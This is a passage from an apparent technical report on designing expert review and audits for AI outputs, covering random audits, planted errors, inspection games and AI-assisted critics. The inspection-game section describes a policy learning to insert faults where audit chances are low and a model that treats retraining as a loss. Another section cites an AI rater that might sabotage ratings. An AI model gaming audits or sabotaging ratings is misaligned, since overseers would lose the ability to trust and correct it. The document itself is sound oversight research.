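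### The same loop in card fraud

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes this loop in a working system. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were genuine, and the system retrains its scoring model on their findings, usually at the end of each day.

The researchers tested several ways of training the model on more than 75 million transactions, again with a limit of 100 checked cards a day. One detector learned only from the investigators' findings. Another, which could not exist in practice, learned from correct labels for every recent transaction. In the larger dataset, learning only from the findings did not reduce the share of cards selected for investigation that were fraudulent, which was 32% for the first detector and 30% for the second.

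But over all transactions, the first detector ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment only 87% of the time, against 96% for the second, so it ranked such pairs wrongly about three times as often. A company that tracked only the success rate of its investigations would have preferred the first detector, even though it was worse at telling fraud from genuine payments overall.

With the combination described earlier, of one detector trained on recent investigations and another on older transactions, 37% of the selected cards were fraudulent, compared with 25% when a single detector learned from both sets of labels.

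The older labels come largely from cardholders, who notice strange charges on their statements and dispute them. After a certain time, the company treats undisputed transactions as genuine. This gives card companies a second source of verdicts that doesn't depend on what the detector flagged. When a code change contains a hidden security hole, there is no equivalent of the cardholder to report it, and the first person to notice may be an attacker. A company that reviews AI outputs therefore usually has to create a second source itself.

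### Random audits and the rule of three

A *random audit* is a review of outputs chosen at random, regardless of the flagger's scores. The fault rate in the audit is therefore an unbiased estimate of the fault rate in the whole group, including faults that the flagger can't detect.

An audit that finds no faults does not show that there are none. If a share p of outputs is bad, the chance that n random outputs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

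(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. After 300 audits without a fault, the fault rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean audits. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons reading a report that an operation has caused no complications so far. If the report covers 30 patients, the true complication rate could be nearly 10%.

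Each fault found raises the limit. With one fault, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so one fault in 300 audits means the rate could be as high as 1.6%. With two faults, it becomes about 6.3. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, all these limits double.

Audits reveal little about what the flagger misses when faults are rare. In the example of a million outputs, the flagger passed 989,921, of which 20 were bad. An audit of 500 of these would have about a 1% chance of including even one bad output. If the company audited 30,000, it would still have about a 55% chance of finding none. If it found none, it could conclude only that the flagger had missed at most 99 bad outputs. Since the flagger caught 80, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. At 20 minutes each, the 30,000 audits would take 10,000 hours.

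Random audits therefore reveal large gaps well, such as a whole kind of fault that the flagger ignores, but they are poor at confirming that a very low fault rate is as low as it seems. They also compete with protective review, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check transactions chosen only because they are informative. An audit programme probably needs its own share of the review budget, which managers can't quietly move to flagged outputs on a busy day.

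In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) measures this competition. In his scheme, a company may automatically approve or block a group of transactions only when random audits show that the error rate is low enough. Everything else goes to an analyst. He tested the scheme with simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets, in this case assuming that error rates did not drift over time.

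| Dataset | Handled automatically | Sent to analysts | Extra audits | Total review work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

The two middle columns come from subtracting values in the other columns. In the last dataset, more than half of the review work went to auditing decisions that the company had already automated. Fewer audits would reduce this work, but the company would then take longer to gather enough evidence to automate anything.

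Deng also proves that past audits can't establish the current error rate unless the company assumes some limit on how fast it changes. Any set of past records is equally consistent with the latest automatic decisions being all right or all wrong. His scheme therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If audits put the error rate below 0.6%, and the company assumes the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, evidence with an average age of three weeks supports an upper limit of 0.9% on the current rate.

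The company has to choose that allowance itself. It may be small for card payments from one week to the next, but probably has to be much larger for a policy that changes with every training update.

### Weighting verdicts by the chance of review

If a company pools the verdicts from flagged reviews and random audits, flagged outputs will be heavily overrepresented. It can correct for this with *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each verdict by one divided by the output's chance of being reviewed.

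For example, a policy produces 10,000 outputs. The flagger selects 200, experts review them all, and 60 are bad. Each of the other 9,800 has a 1 in 49 chance of an audit. The experts audit 200 of these and find two bad outputs. Of the 400 reviewed outputs, 62 are bad, or 15.5%, which is far above the policy's true rate. With weighting, each flagged output counts once and each audited output 49 times, so the estimate is 60 + 2 × 49 = 158 bad outputs, or 1.58%. The flagger caught 60 of these, or about 38%.

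The method works because an output with a 1 in 49 chance of selection counts 49 times if selected and zero times otherwise, so on average it counts once. But large weights magnify chance variation in the estimate. Two faults in the audit are consistent with anything from about 12 to 350 bad outputs among the 9,800, so the 38% is only a rough estimate.

Weighting didn't help when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used it to train a fraud detector on the investigators' findings. The share of fraudulent cards among those selected fell from 32% to 26% in one dataset and from 32% to 25% in the other. They also switched to a different version of their learning algorithm for this test, so the weights may not account for the whole drop. They argue that because the chance of selection rose with the risk of fraud, the weights reduced the influence of the transactions that most resembled fraud. Weighting did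 improve the detector when they drew the training cases at random from transactions above €500.

When investigators check only the top of a ranking, transactions further down have no chance of selection, and weighting the checked cases cannot make up for the missing ones. With random audits, the company sets each transaction's chance of selection, so it knows those chances exactly and can make sure that none is zero. Even then, weights that give a fair estimate of the overall fault rate may not be the best ones for training a flagger to fill a short review list.

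Model predictions can make a small number of human labels go further. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a method that starts with a prediction for every case and corrects it wherever a human label is available. For case i, the corrected value is

gᵢ + (Sᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the model's prediction, Yᵢ is the human label, πᵢ is the chance that a human labels the case, and Sᵢ is 1 if a human did and 0 otherwise. The second term averages out to Yᵢ − gᵢ over repeated random draws, so the whole expression averages out to the human label, however bad the prediction is. A good prediction makes the correction smaller and the estimate less dependent on luck.

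Suppose a model's fault probabilities for 10,000 outputs add up to 120 expected faults. Experts review 500 outputs at random, so each reviewed output has a weight of 20. They find eight faults, while the model's probabilities for the same 500 add up to seven. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 8 × 20 = 160 faults. The combined estimate is 120 + (8 − 7) × 20 = 140, which is lower because the sample happened to include more than its share of outputs with high predicted fault probabilities.

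Wang and Li used the method to estimate how features of texts vary, such as how common hate speech is on different platforms. The best version used another model, trained to predict the human labels from the AI's probabilities. Its error was 8% to 21% lower than that of an estimate from the same number of human labels without AI. If error falls with the square root of the number of labels, that is equivalent to having roughly 20% to 60% more labels. Using the AI's probabilities directly was less reliable, and for hate speech it gave worse estimates than human labels alone with two of the three AI models.

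The gain may be much smaller for faults that the flagger misses. The flagger gave these outputs a low chance of being bad, so its predictions add almost nothing to the estimate, which again depends on how many bad outputs the audit happens to include. A different model might help if it recognises some of the faults that the flagger doesn't.

Quick judgments can also make a budget go further. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between full labels and less expensive judgments of which of two AI answers is closer to the truth. Whether the quick judgments are worth buying depends on how much information they add for their price. Without some full labels, the estimate can stay wrong however many comparisons the company collects. In expert review, a company could use many short checks in its audits, but it would still need some full reviews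 to find out what the short checks miss.

### Planted errors

Some faults are so rare that an affordable audit is unlikely to include one. A company can instead put known faults, called *planted errors*, into ordinary outputs and count how many its process catches. If it sends these outputs straight to the review queue, it tests only the reviewers. To test the flagger as well, it has to plant the errors before the flagger scores the outputs.

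Testing with planted errors takes far fewer cases than random auditing because every case contains a fault. If the flagger catches all of 60 planted security holes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate for such holes. The company must track the planted errors so that none reaches a customer or inflates the measured fault rate.

The catch rate can also give an estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose the process catches 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and 20 real faults. If it catches real faults equally often, there were 25 and it missed five. But the records would be the same if it catches only 20% of real faults, in which case there were 100 and it missed 80.

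Planted errors measure only how well the process catches faults like the planted ones. People plant the faults they can think of, and the flagger has probably trained on many of the same kinds. The real faults it misses are likely to be stranger or subtler, so the estimated catch rate will usually be too high. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of the planted errors. A company can reduce these problems by copying faults found through random audits or customer complaints, and by varying them each time. It still can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has discovered, but a random audit can find one.

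### When the policy responds to audits

The calculations so far assume that the faults don't depend on how the company looks for them. A contractor who profits from cutting corners would take the chance of an audit into account. Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. Let g be what the producer of an output gains from a fault that nobody notices, and L what it loses if an audit exposes the fault, both compared with honest work. If the company audits each output with probability p, and an audit always exposes the fault, cheating gains on average

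(1 − p)g − pL.

This is zero or less when g ≤ p(g + L), so cheating doesn't pay if

p ≥ g / (g + L).

The company needs to audit 10% of outputs if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain. The required rate doesn't depend on how rare faults are, so deterring them can take much less work than measuring them.

Reviewers miss some faults, however. If an audit exposes a fault only half the time, the audit rate has to double, from 10% to 20% in the first case. If it exposes a fault only 5% of the time, cheating is the better strategy even if the company audits every output.

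The condition also has to hold wherever the producer could cheat, not just on average. A company that reviews all flagged outputs and no others may review 10% of its outputs, but outputs with low flagger scores have no chance of review. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) treats the ranking of alerts as a contest with an attacker, and applies this to card fraud by estimating how likely each kind of attack is to trigger each kind of alert. An attacker who knew those chances would choose the attack least likely to lead to an investigation. Random audits limit this advantage by setting a minimum chance of review for every output.

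The company also has to keep auditing when it finds no bad outputs. If an audit costs $50 and catching a bad output saves $5,000, audits pay for themselves only while more than 1 output in 100 is bad. A manager who reconsiders the budget every month would stop auditing once cheating fell below that level, and the producer could then start cheating again. The company can avoid this cycle by committing to an audit rate in advance.

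The meaning of "loss" is less clear for a model in training, which has no wages or reputation, but the closest equivalent is a lower reward. If an unnoticed fault earns g more reward than honest work and an exposed one earns L less, then faulty outputs earn (1 − p)g − pL more than honest ones on average. Reinforcement learning will tend to make faults more common if this difference is positive and rarer if it is negative. This doesn't require the model to know about the audits or weigh the risk, so the inequality describes which behaviour training strengthens rather than a choice the model makes.

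The size of g depends on what the company does with unreviewed outputs. If a reward model or an automated test scores them, a fault that raises those scores has a positive g. If the company trains only on outputs with an expert's verdict, an unreviewed fault gets no reward, and the audit rate no longer determines whether cheating increases expected reward. That depends instead on how often reviewers recognise a fault in the outputs they review, and fewer audits only make learning slower. The drawback is that the policy learns from far fewer outputs.

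A very large penalty, which developers are free to choose, may be a poor substitute for most audits because reviewers sometimes reject good work. With a 10% audit rate, a 5% rate of false rejections and a penalty of 99g, honest work would lose about half of g on average, and the policy might learn to avoid any task that reviewers find hard to judge. Training algorithms also commonly rescale rewards or cap the size of each update, so a penalty 99 times as large may not have 99 times the effect.

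A model might also have aims that extend beyond its current output, and count retraining or withdrawal from use as a loss. The company would then know neither g nor L. If the model stood to gain 99 times as much from one unnoticed fault as it would lose from exposure, the company would have to audit 99% of outputs to remove the gain from cheating. It would have to review practically all outputs where a single fault could do that much damage.

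## Expert reviewers with and without AI assistance

Audits and flags are useful only if reviewers recognise the faults in the outputs they check. A company can organise its reviews in three ways. In *expert-only review*, a person judges the output using ordinary tools. In *assisted review*, an AI points out possible faults or gathers evidence, and the person decides. In a *split*, the AI gives the final verdict on some outputs and people judge the rest. A company can also combine the last two by giving people AI help on the outputs they judge.

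Some writers call an assisted reviewer a "cyborg". In AI safety, the word goes back to *cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal for speeding up alignment research in which a researcher worked with a language model trained only to predict text. The researcher had the model write many continuations of a passage, discarded most of them and carried on from the best. Supporters said that only the human directed the work because such a model has no aims of its own, but critics replied that the model's suggestions also influenced the work's direction.

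An assisted reviewer has a different job, which is to accept or reject finished work. The assistant also tends to offer conclusions, such as "this line has a security hole", which makes the critics' point more important. A reviewer whose attention is drawn to one line may pay less attention to the others.

### The first AI critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of assisted review in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to write and criticise summaries. Reviewers looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human author had deliberately made hard to spot.

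Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI help, and took about as long either way. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it, so invalid criticisms must also have increased, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Assistance also made reviewers harsher. On the model's own summaries, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If a company gave reviewers AI help only on flagged outputs, those outputs would therefore get lower scores even if they were no worse than the rest. A reward model trained on the scores could learn this difference in scoring.

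OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise ChatGPT's programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in these programs and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the same program, which was easier because they knew what the bug was. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

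The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught far more of the planted bugs. Contractors preferred its criticisms to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs that a person had already found in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews, and the second is that they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

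CriticGPT also reported non-existent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its criticisms reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people without help. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unassisted people but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the reviewers mainly contributed by removing false alarms. They didn't always succeed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that some made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

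McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the criticism and, in 24% of cases, found that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without criticisms, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much the criticism helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic picked out. Persuasive but wrong criticisms could also have lowered some ratings. Still, the result suggests that a critic can flag suspicious answers.

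A critic may catch faults that an ordinary scoring model misses. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Two checkers from the same family of models can therefore make partly different mistakes if one gives a score and the other explains what is wrong.

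The critics did not significantly help reviewers with hard competition problems. Reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs passed all the tests, and they could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critics didn't help because the team had sampled many programs to find correct solutions but used little compute on each criticism. A policy that makes many attempts at a task could create the same imbalance in practice.

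### Reviewing changes to a whole code base

CriticGPT reviewed short programs in isolation, but a real code change can break something in another file. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the whole code base and run code. These abilities helped it catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of its comments.

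The designers weigh the value of each comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment costs $50 and a false alarm does another $50 of damage by wearing down the developer's trust. If the possible bug would cost $1,000, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 10% chance of being right. For a $100 bug, the chance has to be above about 67%. An assistant should therefore need much weaker evidence to report a possible security hole than to report a clumsy variable name.

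OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some faults to reduce false alarms, so that developers would trust and use it. For checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate, more sensitive checker, because catching errors matters more there than avoiding false alarms. An expert reviewing a change already flagged as dangerous may also want a more sensitive checker.

Invented faults remain a problem in AI code review. *HalluJudge* (2026) uses software projects at Atlassian to test a second model that checks whether review comments fit the code they refer to. The best version had precision and recall of 0.85, so about 15% of the comments it marked as invented were sound, and it missed about 15% of the invented ones.

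An assistant can also be right that a program is faulty but wrong about the reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most studies of oversight check only whether the judge's final decision was correct. They built datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and other subjects, with the errors marked by experts, so researchers can check whether a critic finds the right one. A wrong reason may do no harm if the company only blocks the change. But if the company trains on the written criticism, the policy learns to correct a nonexistent fault and may repeat the real one.

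### Splitting the cases between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues for combining people and AI. *Complementarity* means that the combination does better than either alone, which is possible only if people and AI make different mistakes. The researchers expect people to remain useful even when AI is more accurate on average, because AI ability is uneven and a policy that learns to exploit one kind of rater may not fool the other. They also warn that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings.

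The researchers tested the idea on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters had to classify each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater researched each sentence online and answered 50 times. Its most common answer became its rating, and the share of valid answers that matched it became its confidence. If confidence was 62% or lower, human raters decided by majority vote instead.

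In this study, people judged 280 sentences and were right on 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the AI. People then received the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or conclusion.

| Arrangement | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Split, people without help | 89.3% |
| Split, people with the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

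Splitting the sentences between the AI and people corrected about 30 more than AI alone, and the evidence added nearly 40 more. But the AI made about 236 errors in total, and these figures imply that roughly 125 were in sentences it was confident about, which no person checked. A company would therefore still need to randomly audit the cases the AI decides alone.

The form of assistance made a large difference. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of people. On the low-confidence sentences, seeing only the AI's evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's conclusion was right, people who saw only its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its conclusion was wrong, the two groups did about equally well.

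Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and conclusions raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But it made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing arguments for both sides, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor harmed.

In a later round, the raters had more practice, and individual accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the AI's evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and seeing its reasoning, conclusions and confidence made raters less accurate. Experts start with more skill than these online workers, so they may gain less from the same help.

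Practice may also have contributed to the 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part in that test. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the result look slightly better than it would on new cases.

### When the combination does worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

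*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work with AI agents that find new studies and extract their results. With the newer studies included, there is still an average loss, estimated at 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

An AI and a reviewer together can be less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer in 70%, and the reviewer accepts the AI's answer in 80% of cases and overrules it in the rest. If the decision to overrule has nothing to do with which of them is right, the combination is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of cases. The reviewer improves on the AI only by recognising which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

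The DeepMind experiment made this easier by splitting up the cases and sending people the ones where they were better than the AI. When people rated all the sentences, they did not match the AI alone, even with AI help. Having an expert with an AI assistant review every output is therefore a poor default. But a company may have good reason to accept somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary cases if it doesn't trust the AI to judge a dangerous one. Average results from ordinary experiments don't include the harm done when an AI lets a serious fault through on purpose.

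*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Jain and colleagues surveyed earlier research and concluded that the usual remedies, such as showing the AI's numerical confidence or explaining its answer, do not reliably help people judge when to trust it and can increase over-reliance. Contrasting explanations reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, probably because it makes them examine the case themselves. In expert review, the reviewer would record a provisional verdict before seeing the assistant's criticisms, which would make the review take longer.

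Assistance can also make experts' mistakes more alike. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI criticism of a scientific paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own criticisms, had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper can't establish a general effect, but it illustrates a risk. When a company asks several experts to review an important output and they all start from the same AI criticism, their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

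Over-reliance can also lead people to skip their own review. Trębacz and colleagues consider it a serious risk that teams will treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. A fault the assistant misses may then get less human attention than it would have without the assistant.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too.

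People who rarely see a target may miss it because they come to demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) study the low-prevalence effect as this kind of shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Another explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

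Flagging makes reviewers see faults more often. In the earlier example, only 1 in 10,000 of the policy's outputs was bad. Among the outputs that the first flagger picked out, about 1 in 125 was bad, and among those left after the second checker, about 1 in 5. Flagging may therefore make the experts more alert. By the same reasoning, reviewers are most likely to miss faults in random audits, where almost every output is good. If they know that an output comes from a random audit, they may expect it to be good and overlook a fault. The company will then underestimate how many bad outputs its flagger misses.

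The company could mix random audit outputs and flagged outputs in one queue without telling reviewers which are which. If it added 372 random outputs to the 372 flagged ones, about 1 in 10 outputs in the queue would be bad. Reviewers would lose some useful information because they could no longer see why the flagger picked an output. As a compromise, the company could reveal the flagger's reasons only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

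Successful training makes faults rarer and may make reviewers worse at finding the ones that remain. Suppose training cuts the share of faulty outputs in a queue of 1,000 from 50% to 1%, and reviewers miss faults at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. They would find 465 of 500 faults before training and 7 of 10 afterwards. The number of faults would fall by a factor of 50, but the number in the company's records would fall by a factor of 66.

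The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including pairing searchers and making them respond more slowly. The only method that worked was adding short periods with many targets and telling searchers how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. Planted errors could serve the same purpose in expert review, but reviewers would probably then give some good outputs bad verdicts, and the policy would learn from those too.

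Nearly all this evidence comes from studies of people searching images, often for a few seconds each. An expert who spends 20 minutes reading a code change may behave differently. A company can test this by varying the share of planted errors in the queue and measuring how often reviewers catch them.

### When the assistant shares the policy's blind spots

An AI assistant helps most when it catches faults that the reviewer would miss. Suppose an expert misses 40% of faults and an assistant misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 8% of faults get past both, but if the assistant misses only faults that the expert also misses, 20% do. The individual miss rates are the same in both cases, so the company has to measure how often the expert and the assistant miss the same fault.

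The assistant may also rate the policy's work too highly if both come from the same model. *Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need independent ratings of quality to measure self-preference. For example, a model might give its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers 6, while experts give them 7 and 6. One point of the two-point gap then reflects quality, and the other reflects self-preference.

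For a reviewer that looks for faults, the equivalent test is whether it catches its own model's faults as often as equally difficult faults from other sources. OpenAI's code reviewer offers some evidence, since its underlying model, GPT-5.1-Codex, also writes code. Trębacz and colleagues varied the compute available to the reviewer and measured how many known bugs it found. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in its own model's code, and its performance on the model's code fell more quickly as they reduced compute.

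In ordinary use, authors made a change after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the model, slightly less than the 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

These results fit the idea of shared blind spots, but the model's bugs may just be harder to find. The test could also understate the problem, because its known bugs were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had then confirmed. Any kind of bug that both generations of AI reviewer overlook would be missing from the test. A better test would use bugs that people found without AI help, or that were discovered only after release.

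Using the same model as policy and critic does have an advantage, because the critic should know about any mistake the policy knows about. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write and criticise summaries for this reason. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. Even so, the researchers found signs that the models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw. A critic with the policy's knowledge is therefore useful only if training gets it to report what it knows.

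A company can reduce the dependence by using another developer's assistant, although models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses. It can also limit the assistant to gathering evidence, as in the DeepMind experiment, or compare its comments with reviews by experts who worked without it.

### Experts who each know part of the answer

For some outputs, no single expert can reach a verdict, even with an AI assistant. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial judgments.

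Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the company picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in that field is right. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option, which the researchers call a *complementary label*.

Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of "no" questions on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. An AI that is right never picks a ruled-out option. One that is wrong picks it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. Therefore

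1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

This method estimates an AI's accuracy without requiring anyone to know the right answer to any of the questions. With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 92% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer. To match the precision of n correct answers, the company needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels. With four options (K) and an accuracy of 80% (A), that is 3.5 times as many labels, but with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many. The method therefore works best when there are few options and the AI is already fairly accurate.

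Yin and colleagues tested the method on several question sets. When an AI sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, its estimated accuracy was 70.4% using ordinary labels and 68.8% using complementary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, ordinary labels gave an estimate of 19.4%, and complementary labels gave a very uncertain estimate of 10.8%. They also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

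The specialists in these experiments were simulated from the known answers, so unlike real specialists, they never made mistakes. If there are four options, the AI's true accuracy is 80%, and specialists wrongly reject the right answer 10% of the time when asked about it, the estimated accuracy would fall to about 73%. A policy would also lose reward for correct answers in fields where specialists are too quick to reject them.

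Yin and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging, where engineers responsible for different parts of a product can each say whether a bug comes from their part. This fits the multiple-choice form if the bug has a single source. Deciding whether to accept a code change is different, because the change may contain several faults or none. A database engineer and a security engineer can each rule out faults in their own area, but the company can accept the change only if every area is clear. Even then, both may miss a fault in how their parts interact, because neither is responsible for checking that.

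## Turning reviews into training signal

Suppose the flagger picks out a code change that adds a button for downloading invoices. The button works, but the code never checks that an invoice belongs to the customer who requests it, so any customer can download other customers' invoices. An expert rejects the change, which stops this one fault. The rejection's value as training data depends on what the expert writes down and which model the company trains on it.

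### What each form of verdict teaches

| Form of verdict | Verdict on the invoice change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Where the fault is and how serious it is |
| Score | 20 out of 100 | Where the fault is |
| Comparison | Worse than a second attempt at the same task | Whether either attempt is good enough |
| Written criticism | Nothing checks who owns the invoice | The exact code that would fix it |
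| Corrected version | The same change with the check added | Why the expert made the edit |

A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the answer is predictable. If a share p of the reviewed outputs is bad, each label carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 0.08 bits when 1 output in 100 is bad, and 0.72 bits when 1 in 5 is, as in the queue that the second checker left in the earlier example. A label from that queue is therefore about nine times as informative.

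Some of the apparent detail in a score from 0 to 100 is noise. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had a language model grade the same short story several times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If such errors follow a bell curve, two equally good stories will get scores at least six points apart about a third of the time.

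*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people find it easier to give consistent comparisons between two outputs than consistent scores. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

An expert can also compare more than two outputs at once. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people answering three kinds of question about whether words are positive or negative, then simulated how many answers a simple classifier needs to reach 75% accuracy. The last column of the table below is the product of the previous two columns.

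| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Reading a code change may take 20 minutes, whereas reading a word takes an instant. If code required the same numbers of answers as words and reading took up all the time, single labels would take 437 hours, picking one of four would take 624, and ranking four would take 255. An expert who has read four changes should therefore rank them all, since reading takes most of the time.

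Because a written criticism identifies the fault, a reward model trained on it can learn to recognize the same fault in very different outputs. For example, a model that has learned to detect missing ownership checks can give a low score to a change to the order-history page that lacks one, even if that page shares almost no code with the invoice button.

An expert's corrected version of an output shows the policy what to write. Pairing it with the original also gives an unusually precise comparison, because the two differ only where the expert changed something. Two separate attempts by the policy might differ in a hundred lines, and a single comparison can't show which of those differences mattered. But corrections probably take experts longer than other kinds of feedback, and some experts who can spot a fault can't fix it.

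### Three models that can learn from a verdict

The company can use a verdict to train the policy directly, to train the reward model, or to train the flagger.

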